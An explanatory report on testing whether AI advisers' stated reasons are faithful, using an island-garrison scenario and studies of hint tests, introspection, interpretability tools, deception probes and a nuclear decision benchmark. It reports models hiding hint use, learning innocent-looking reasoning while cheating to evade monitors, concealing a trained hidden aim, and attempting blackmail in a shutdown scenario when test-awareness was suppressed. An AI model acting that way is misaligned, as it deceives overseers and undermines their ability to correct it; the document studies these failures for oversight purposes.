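Even when a step determines the answer, it may not accurately show where the answer came from. Barez and colleagues give the example of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and a false hint that these add up to 32. A model could copy the false sum into its working and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. The written sum would affect the answer, but a reader would not see that it came from the hint.

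### Removing one reason at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted reasoning steps instead of corrupting them, which let them test 16 models, including closed ones that outsiders can't inspect. They measured necessity, the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency, the share of steps that lead to the same answer on their own. Their score multiplies necessity by one minus sufficiency. When OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, its necessity was 88.3% and its sufficiency 1.6%, for a score of about 0.87. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% and a sufficiency of 98.2%, for a score of almost zero.

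Basu and Chakraborty describe reasoning like GPT-5.4's as decorative. They call reasoning "scaffolding" when writing the steps helps but no particular step matters. Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of school mathematics problems right when it had to answer immediately and 96% when it could reason first, yet removing a single step changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Barez and colleagues similarly describe models that solved more problems when researchers let them produce meaningless dots before answering. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from the extra computation rather than the text's content.

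A low necessity score doesn't prove that reasoning is decorative. Suppose the island file contains an intercepted order to land and photographs of troops boarding, either of which would justify the garrison. Removing one leaves the recommendation unchanged because the other still supports it, but both are genuine reasons. Two sufficient lines of reasoning are enough to bring necessity down to zero, so Basu and Chakraborty are wrong to reply that, on this explanation, GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 independent lines. The model also still has the original question and may work out the missing step again. A high score is therefore better evidence that the steps matter than a low score is that they don't.

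The experiment that most resembles weighing a crisis used invented tasks with varying amounts of conflicting evidence. For example, a review might call the acting terrible but the story beautiful. The table shows the share of reasoning steps whose removal changed the answer, with 100 examples of each task.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
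| Review with one cue | 8% | 3% | 18% | 100% |
| Review with conflicting cues | 28% | 35% | 30% | 99% |
| Task with several features | 7% | 11% | 35% | 66% |
| Arithmetic in sequence | 18% | 7% | 43% | 98% |

Basu and Chakraborty write that conflicting cues produced the highest necessity in all three models with otherwise decorative reasoning. Their figures show this for DeepSeek and Claude but not for GPT-OSS-120B, although conflict raised its necessity too. The increase makes sense because removing a reason is more likely to change the answer when the considerations are evenly matched. It may reflect the evidence more than how the models reason, since a mixed review has fewer spare reasons on either side.

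A crisis usually contains conflicting cues of this kind. The landing craft may be loaded while storms approach and the neighbour's trade minister keeps talking. On this evidence, a model's stated reasons probably matter more there than when the cues all agree. But even with conflicting cues, removing a reasoning step left the answer unchanged about two-thirds of the time in three of the four models. Judging a film review is also much simpler than forecasting what a cabinet will do.

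### Where the results conflict

A model's stated reasoning can appear faithful in one test and not in another. GPT-OSS-120B came second of 12 in Young's hint test, with 84.9%, but removing a step changed only 0.3% of its answers in the ordinary film-review test. The tests used different questions, but they also measure different aspects of faithfulness. A model could mention the cue that decided its answer while also listing steps that had no effect on it. Staff therefore need both kinds of test to check whether a memorandum is faithful.

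Results for mathematics are harder to reconcile. In Basu and Chakraborty's test, removing a step changed the answers of two versions of DeepSeek-R1 more than 90% of the time. In Jia and Mu's test, a smaller model trained on R1's output followed planted errors in school mathematics only 5.1% of the time. Model size may explain part of the difference. The type of intervention may also matter, because a model that continues writing can correct a wrong number, while one that has to answer from incomplete working may not be able to fill the gap. Altered reasoning may also be so unlike what a model normally writes that the model's response to it reveals little about normal use.

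Basu and Chakraborty conclude that models use their reasoning steps because of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The evidence for this is weak. Grok-4's developer hasn't disclosed how its reasoning mode was trained. Basu and Chakraborty infer from the mode's behavior that it lacked this training, so it can't count as independent support for their conclusion. They also class GPT-OSS-120B as a general-purpose model, but Young lists it as trained with reinforcement learning. They themselves cite work by Han and colleagues in which rewarding only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

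### Reading the reasoning for warning signs

Reasoning that leaves things out can still be useful. Monitorability is the degree to which someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect something important about its behaviour, which is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. If a chain of thought contains "the minister clearly wants a garrison", staff can see that the minister's preference may have influenced the recommendation, even if the reasoning omits ten other influences.

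Defenders of monitoring a model's written reasoning argue that a model can't carry out a complicated plan without writing some of it down, so the reasoning should reveal the most in the most dangerous cases. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues found that written reasoning exposed models that were cheating on their training tasks. But when the developers also rewarded the models for reasoning that looked innocent to a monitor, the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating. Before relying on a model's reasoning as a warning system, a government should therefore ask the supplier whether training rewarded the model for how its reasoning looks.

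The staff can also learn more from a warning sign in the chain of thought than from the absence of one. A mention of the minister's wishes gives them something to investigate, but they learn little if there is no mention, because many of the models in hint tests followed a hint without mentioning it.

Researchers often forget that a model's chain of thought may not show how it computes its answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that it does. Among medical papers, the share was 14 of 35. The overall figure is approximate, because in a check of 100 papers, GPT-4o's label was within one level of the human label on a five-level scale only 80% of the time.

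### Asking the system about itself

The staff could also ask the system whether the minister's preference affected its answer, but the reply would come from the same model and might be invented. A version of Claude 3.5, for example, added 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with the final digits. When researchers asked about its method, it instead described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

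To find out whether models can ever report on their own internal states, researchers have to know what those states are. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore inserted known states into a model. He recorded the model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control text, which left a pattern for "all caps". He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity in only some trials, and asked what it noticed. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed to concern loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the answer.

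Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state, and doesn't come from the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also register the state before describing it. Otherwise, a pattern for "love" might make the model finish "I am thinking about" with "love" without recognizing its own state. The experiments give only indirect evidence that the model registers the state first. It has to answer whether it notices anything unusual before describing it, and a pattern for "all caps" shouldn't by itself produce a yes.

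Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept most often, but only about 20% of the time, even when Lindsey used the most favourable layer and strength. Some other models also succeeded, but less often. Even successful reports may include invented details. For example, nobody can verify a model's description of the thought as "overly intense".

A model that always claimed to notice an injected thought would never miss one, so successes must be counted carefully. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) scores detecting an injected thought separately from naming the right concept, and gives no credit for the name if the model mentions noticing a thought only afterwards. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes the model begin its answer with a 1 for no injection or a 2 for an injection, so it can't base that choice on anything it has already written.

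A model may also detect something internally and still deny it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters. The model normally denied that anything had happened, although its internal activity contained clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. When the researchers also gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. A system's denial of an influence is therefore poor evidence that the influence was absent, at least when the denial depends this much on what else the model has read.

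The same model only partly identified the concepts. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would convey about 3.2 bits of information, but the model's reports conveyed 1.05 bits with the document and 0.61 without it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title, that the ability doesn't depend on which concept researchers inject. An AI adviser with that ability might detect that something had influenced it but name the wrong influence.

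Another of Lindsey's experiments is relevant to cross-examining a system about its answers. He forced Claude Opus 4.1 to answer with an irrelevant word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. It normally replied that the word was an accident. But if he had added the pattern for "bread" to its internal activity before the forced answer, it accepted the word as intentional. So the model drew on its earlier activity rather than merely inventing a reply, but someone who could alter that activity could also make it say it had intended an answer that it hadn't chosen.

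All these tests concern whether a model can detect a conspicuous concept that researchers have planted. A government needs to know whether the landing craft or the minister's preference decided the recommendation, which is harder to determine. A model could detect that it was "thinking about" both and still be unable to identify which one made the difference.

### People invent reasons too

Human advisers also give reasons that aren't the real ones. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people often explain their choices with plausible stories that leave out what influenced them. In studies of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, the hemisphere that controls speech would explain an action that the other had started, even though it had no access to the cause. A general who recommends a garrison may sincerely cite deterrence when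 he was really influenced by the humiliation of an earlier retreat.

Barez and colleagues give three reasons to demand more faithful explanations from a machine than from a person. People in critical jobs face other checks, such as documents and licences. People don't normally learn to separate what they say from what they think, while training can teach a model to do so. Researchers may also inspect a model's internal activity, whereas law and morality limit how anyone may investigate a person's thoughts. The argument about training is the weakest for strategic advice, because diplomats and politicians get a lot of practice at concealing their motives. The other two are stronger, although inspecting a model is useful only if the methods can identify what a particular recommendation depended on.

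Over time, the government also gathers a different kind of evidence about a person. A minister who has worked with a colonel for ten years may have learned that she overestimates navies and becomes cautious after a failure. He can compare the reasons she gave last year with what she did when the facts changed, and she remembers enough of the earlier case to explain any difference.

A language model has less history to examine than the colonel, but the staff can run experiments on it that nobody could run on her. She can't forget the minister's preference and write her assessment again. The staff can give the model the same brief in 50 new conversations that include the preference and 50 that don't. If it recommends a garrison 40 times with the preference and 22 times without, the preference almost certainly has an effect, even if none of the 100 memoranda mentions it. The experiment shows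 only a general tendency, so it can't establish whether the preference decided the one memorandum the minister received.

Questioning the model about last year's advice works less well. If it has no record of the earlier conversation, it has to construct an explanation for text it is, in effect, reading for the first time. The staff can give it the old recommendation, but when hints changed the models' answers in Young's test, the models acknowledged reminders of their own earlier answers least often.

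## Can the basis of a recommendation be found in the model's internal activity?

Running the island brief 100 times can show that the minister's preference affects the model's advice in general. To find out whether that preference determined the advice in one particular memorandum, researchers have to examine the internal activity that produced it. They can trace which parts of the activity led to an answer, train a second model to describe the activity in words, or train a detector to flag statements that the model represents as false.

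### Tracing an answer backwards

A single artificial neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so a list of active neurons explains very little. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, with 30 million "features" in place of the neurons. Few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers run the substitute on one prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the next word. They then discard the weak connections and group similar features by hand to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from the prompt to that word.

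Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers also have to test it on the real model. When they asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". The graph contained one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

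The same method showed the model working backwards on a trigonometry problem from the user's suggested answer of 4. The model couldn't compute the cosine it needed, and the graph traced its intermediate value, 0.8, to the suggested 4 and to the 5 it would multiply by next. Suppressing the features for these numbers moved the model away from 0.8, and changing the suggested answer made the written working end at the new one. On a similar problem it could solve, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

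A staff would want this kind of evidence about the minister's preference. But the graph didn't show why the model used the hint, because the method takes as given how the model moves information from one word to another. A graph of the recommendation might likewise show that the minister's preference influenced it without showing why.

The method also explains only part of what happens inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph explains one word of a memorandum that may have hundreds. If the model has already written "deterrence favours a garrison" in its chain of thought, the graph for "reinforce" may lead back mainly to that sentence, which must then be traced too. A trained analyst usually takes an hour or two to understand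 a graph, and checking it can take longer.

### Translating activity into words

Reading internal activity would be much quicker if another model could describe it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activity. Someone could ask such an oracle whether the activity behind the island memorandum represents a superior's preference. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on model-auditing tests.

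Activation oracles' answers can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how further training gave oracles blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's "no" may mean only that it can't report the concept. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence can be almost unrelated to whether its answer is correct.

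Researchers usually train oracles on questions whose answers they already know, which limits the training material. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this limit by using two copies of the model. The first copy receives a snapshot of the activity in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second copy reads only the description and tries to recreate the snapshot. Both copies first learn from Claude's summaries of the text up to the point where the snapshot was taken. The first copy then earns a higher reward the more closely the second copy's reconstruction matches the original snapshot.

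The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average squared error to the average squared error of always guessing the mean snapshot. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the mean scores 0. The versions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that each version reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and that the score compares snapshots without checking whether any statement in the description is true. The scores therefore don't mean that the descriptions explain 60% to 80% of the computation.

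To check the descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme that normally ends in "rabbit", the description of its activity mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice, converted both descriptions back into activity and added the difference to the model's own activity. This changed the rhyme as intended in about half of the attempts. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English request in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples with translated questions but untranslated answers.

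The details of these descriptions are often false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 version's claims about the theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about people, places or other entities and 24% of its claims about details. A description of the island memorandum might therefore correctly indicate that the model was concerned with a superior's wishes but misidentify the superior.

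The post also reports a more worrying experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It compared a version trained normally with one that started from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false. After training, their reconstruction scores were 0.70 and 0.68, although 99.3% of the second version's claims were implausible. Both versions often quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have given the second most of what it needed to score well. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. The experiment used only one model with limited training, and Claude judged the claims, so the figures may not hold for larger models. But the comparison shows that a good reconstruction score is not evidence that a description is true.

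Šekrst and Geld point out that a description can contain enough information to identify a state without explaining what the state does. A passport number, for example, identifies a traveller but doesn't reveal why she is travelling. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions became more informative during training. Many of them could still be false, because a false statement can help the second copy identify the state if the first copy uses it consistently.

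Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They look for themes that recur at several points and confirm them by other methods. If descriptions of the island memorandum kept mentioning a wish to please, a staff could likewise run the brief again without the minister's preference.

### The words a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides much stronger evidence about what a model uses. Its method, the Jacobian lens, turns the model's internal activity at any point into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to use. To build the lens, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in the activity would affect the chance of the model writing each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. Most of the tests were on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

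When the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list contained "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

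These representations make up a small part of the model's activity, never more than 10% of its variance. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the rest affected the model's answers as much. They found a representation of each unstated step without using the lens, then split it into the part the lens could express and the remainder. Swapping the expressible part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers also kept the expressible part from changing in response. The model's reasoning therefore relied mainly on the part it could put into words, although most of the information about the concept was in the remainder.

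The lens doesn't cover everything a model does. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal representations. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues accept that well-practised bad behaviour might also bypass these representations. If training had made the island adviser recommend firm action by habit, the lens might show nothing unusual.

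The lens can also reveal concerns that a model hasn't mentioned. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the list included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the words that signalled a test, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still refused in most runs, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising the test. But an AI adviser that a government tries out in war games may behave differently in a real crisis.

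The autoencoders revealed similar signs in Opus 4.6. According to the website Noqta, the signs appeared in about 16% of tests involving destructive coding tasks and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. Šekrst and Geld object that the model might be detecting that the text looks artificial, without believing that it is being tested. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 links the suppressed words to what the model wrote and did, but it doesn't fully rule out this explanation either.

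### Flagging what the model represents as false

Unlike an attribution graph or a description, a detector checks only for a specific property, such as dishonesty. To build one, researchers record a model's activity during honest and dishonest statements, train a probe to separate the two, and set a score above which it raises an alarm. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, in situations such as concealing insider trading. At a setting that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They still considered this performance too weak for a robust defence.

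If deception is rare, even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms. Suppose the detector performed equally well on strategic memoranda, and 100 out of 10,000 were deceptive. It would catch at least 95 of those but also flag 99 honest ones, so about half its alarms would be false. The score also doesn't show how the model arrived at a recommendation. And if the model sincerely but wrongly represents the exercise as cover for a landing when it is routine, even a perfect lie detector would not flag the mistake.

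It is also hard to show that a detector responds to what the model represents as true. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who had shown that earlier probes failed on negated sentences, argue that many other properties correlate with truth, such as being commonly said. Most true sentences in a training set are also familiar, so a probe could learn to recognise familiarity instead. In the island example, the probe might then classify "weakness invites aggression" as true because commentators repeat it, whether or not it applies to this neighbour.

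Researchers can check whether a detector tracks truth or familiarity by testing it on popular misconceptions, which are familiar but false, and on obscure truths. They can also alter the activity it detects and see whether the model's later inferences change. A marker for truth should affect those inferences, but a marker for familiarity need not. These tests work only where researchers know the answers, so they don't cover the forecast of what the neighbour's cabinet will do.

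Even an accurate probe may find information that the model doesn't use. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) describes other ways to overrate a probe when a model must choose between acting and doing nothing. The model in that study read conversations and decided whether to speak up. Speaking up was appropriate only about 13% of the time, so a probe that always predicted silence would be right about 87% of the time. A probe that reads the activity at the end of the chain of thought may also only detect a decision that the model has already written down. The island adviser faces the same kind of choice, because it can recommend leaving the garrison at home. A useful probe would have to be more accurate than always guessing "no garrison", and it would have to predict the decision before the written reasoning revealed it.

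### Searching for a hidden aim

An adviser might favour a garrison because of an aim it learned in training and never mentions. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained such an aim into a model to find out whether auditors could discover it. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score answers during training. Marks and colleagues gave their model documents about supposed biases in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and then trained it to satisfy some of these biases. They also penalised it for mentioning them. The model began to satisfy biases that the training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

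Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three had access to its weights (the strengths of its connections) and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed. The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data, so their success doesn't show that examining the model's internal activity would have been enough.

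In later work on the same model, Lindsey and colleagues used those tools to find a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 of the short dialogues they tried, but in only 1 of 100 when they removed the dialogue format. One learned bias was to add a rhyme about the task after a poem. Suppressing the features for the biases cut the chance of such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. But the model recommended chocolate mostly through a direct habit that didn't depend on those features. So even when auditors find a hidden aim, it may not be the main cause of a particular answer.

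Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" in the lens's lists even when the question was unrelated, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the hidden aim. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor normally wouldn't. In a harder test, AI agents investigated the model on their own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with an autoencoder did better than those without and could succeed without the training data. Noqta puts their success rate at only 12% to 15%, compared with under 3% for agents without one.

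An ordinary AI adviser might acquire an aim similar to the one implanted in these audits. If the people or models that scored its training answers gave decisive memos higher scores, it could learn to recommend action because doing so sounds decisive. This aim might be harder to find than the implanted one, since no set of documents describes it. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their methods could easily miss an important problem, and that finding nothing should reassure an auditor only slightly.

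### What researchers could test on the island

None of these studies applied its method to military or diplomatic advice. The table shows how researchers with full access to the model might use the tools on the memorandum today.

| Part of the memorandum | What they could test | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of the facts | Whether the model registered that the landing craft are loaded, and whether changing this changes the advice | Whether the report is accurate |
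| Causal claim | Whether the advice depends on a representation of the neighbour being deterred | Whether a garrison would deter it |
| Forecast | Which response the model seems to expect | Whether the cabinet would respond that way |
| Weighing of aims | Whether the minister's preference or a known bias affected the advice | Which other unstated aims affected it |

The reading of the facts is again the easiest part to test. The causal claim, like the answer to the spider question, depends on an intermediate step, but deterrence is a much less definite concept than an animal. The tools may also work poorly on the calculation that puts the threshold at 0.2, since Gurnee and colleagues' swaps worked well for countries but not for number words.

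Several explanations may fit the same activity. Suppose researchers suppress a pattern and the recommendation changes from "reinforce" to "wait". The pattern might represent an expected landing, the minister's wish or a general readiness to act. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network may have no single correct division into parts, just as a biologist can study the same animal as organs or as cells. The paper proposes judging each description by how well it helps researchers predict the network's behaviour and intervene on it for a given purpose.

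That is a good answer when two descriptions are compatible, but the staff needs to know which of these three is right, because only an expected landing would be a reason to send troops. Researchers could distinguish them by suppressing the pattern and asking the model other questions. This should also make the model less likely to recommend evacuating the island's fishing villages if the pattern represents an expected landing, but should leave that advice unchanged if it represents the minister's wish for a garrison. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test, swapping "France" for "China" and checking whether the model's answers about the capital, language and continent all changed. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 such swaps with countries, animals, months and numbers, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap, so a failed prediction would be weak evidence against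 an explanation.

These methods all require access to the model's internal activity, which a buyer of a closed model doesn't have. The supplier could run the tests and hand over the results, but the government would then be relying on the supplier's account of its own product. The government could instead use the contract to require the supplier to give independent auditors access. With an open model, the government's own researchers could run the tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code, along with trained autoencoders for several open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model. But what researchers learn about an open model may not hold for the closed model that wrote the memorandum.

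## Does the advice change when it should, and only then?

A government that can't look inside a closed model can still test its advice by changing the question and comparing the answers. If the garrison advice rests on the reasons in the memorandum, it should change when those reasons no longer hold and stay the same when only unrelated details change.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, express the two tests as equations. Let f be the model, x the brief and g a change to the brief. In an invariance test the answer should stay the same, so f(g(x)) = f(x). In a counterfactual test it should change to match, so f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the expected change to the answer. One of their examples of failed invariance is sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer towards the user's view, as the island adviser might shift its answer towards the minister's.

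### Testing the island system

Suppose the brief gives the original numbers (100 for losing the island, 10 for a garrison that halves the risk) and sets p at 0.3, and the system correctly recommends a garrison. The staff then changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the brief | What the advice should do |
|---|---|
| Ask again in a new conversation | Stay |
| List "wait" before "reinforce" | Stay |
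| Reword it, or scan it in a new font | Stay |
| Double both losses, to 200 and 20 | Stay |
| Make the garrison cost 20 but remove all the risk | Stay |
| Lower p to 0.1 | Change to "wait" |
| Say that a garrison would provoke a landing | Change to "wait" |

The two changes to the losses are useful because they look important but leave the threshold at 0.2. A system that has only learned to advise against expensive garrisons might fail these tests. A system that recommended a garrison for every brief would pass all five invariance tests but fail both counterfactual tests, so the staff needs both kinds.

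Because answers vary between runs, the staff should compare how often the system recommends a garrison rather than compare single answers. With 20 runs of each version, a fall from 18 recommendations to 3 is clear evidence that the change mattered, while a fall from 14 to 11 could easily be chance. The staff could also try several values of p. If the memorandum's reasoning is genuine, the recommendation should be rare below 0.2 and common above it. Some inconsistency near the threshold does little harm, because at a p of 0.21 the garrison lowers the expected loss only from 21 to 20.5, compared with a drop from 50 to 35 at a p of 0.5.

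The staff has to decide in advance which details are irrelevant, and it can get this wrong. For example, it might rename the exercise from "Autumn Shield" to "Reunion" on the assumption that the name is irrelevant, when a leader who chose the second name may have been announcing his intentions.

In a harder version of these tests, the system must estimate p from the brief's description of the landing craft. If the craft are empty, the system should recommend a garrison less often, although nobody can say exactly how much less.

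### Can a reader predict the next answer?

The staff can also use changed briefs to test the system's explanation of its advice. If the explanation of why it recommended a garrison is accurate, an officer who has read it should be better at predicting what the system will recommend when the facts change.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this property counterfactual simulatability, and says an explanation should be general enough for the reader to infer the model's answers to other questions and precise enough for those inferences to be correct. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader will expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the second answer is true. The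 explanation "Weakness invites aggression" misleads in the same way if the system advises against a garrison whenever one would provoke the neighbour.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one task, a model read a description of a patient, judged whether the patient had heart disease and explained its judgement. A second model then predicted the first model's judgement of another patient, who differed in no more than two features. It predicted once without the explanation and once with it. Five models served as predictors.

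Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Since the predictors were often right without them, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible. For example, if a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so the best model's explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes.

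Mayne and colleagues tested whether a general argument for the same verdict would have helped the predictors just as much. They gave the predictors explanations written by other models that had reached the same verdict, and these helped less, even when the other model was stronger. This is some of the best evidence that a model's stated reasons contain information about that particular model. It doesn't show that the reasons caused the answer, because an explanation can reveal a model's habits without identifying what produces them.

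The average also hides some bad failures. For 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one case, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the number of deaths is equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

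People may gain less from explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations were persuasive but didn't indicate how the model would answer the new question, and a few readers abandoned a correct prediction because of them. When language models made the predictions, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for a strong model and 30 for a weaker one.

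The human study was small and GPT-4 is an old model, so explanations from newer systems may help people more. But the result is a good reason for the staff to test its own officers instead of relying on scores from model predictors. Each officer could read the memorandum, predict whether the system will still recommend a garrison if the landing craft are in dry dock, and record their confidence. If reading the memorandum makes officers more confident but no more accurate, the explanations are doing harm.

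### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In a 2024 invariance test of military advice, Shrivastava and colleagues reworded their Taiwan Strait brief in 20 ways that kept its meaning. Even at temperature 0, the recommendations differed in meaning. For three of the four OpenAI models, they differed about as much as repeated answers to a single brief did at a temperature of 0.2. Lowering the temperature therefore wouldn't have made those models consistent for officers who phrase things differently. But the researchers scored differences between whole texts, so their results don't show how often the basic decision changed.

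*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured decisions directly by giving models a fixed list of options. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, and the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation in a crisis and 25 each concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country makes the decision and adding sentences to the text. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new random order every time, producing 380,560 responses.

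In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of responses recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu AI's GLM. Nearly all of these recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of responses.

The models often disagreed with themselves:

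| Model | Prompts on which all five runs agreed | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight | 43% | 24% |

Agreement across all five runs on 43% of prompts is compatible with quite a strong preference. If a model picks one of two options 85% of the time, the chance that five runs all pick it is 0.85<sup>5</sup>, or about 44%. If the model chose between the two with equal probability, all five runs would agree only about 6% of the time.

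The preference can't be equally strong on every prompt, though. If each prompt had one option that the model chose 85% of the time, at least four runs would agree on about 84% of prompts, but in the benchmark they did so on 67%. The models must have answered some prompts almost the same way every time and varied much more on others.

Full agreement also becomes less likely as the number of runs grows, even if the model stays the same. The model with the 85% preference would give the same advice in all 20 runs only 4% of the time. A staff learns more from the share of runs that favour each option. If 85% of runs favour a garrison, a minister who receives a single memorandum has a 15% chance of reading the opposite advice.

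Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options on every run, so some of the disagreement may come from the order of the options. This effect seems to have been small in the escalation scenarios, where the models chose each of the five positions between 16.5% and 22.7% of the time. In arms control, however, Llama picked the second of two options 65% of the time, while an unbiased model would have picked it about half the time.

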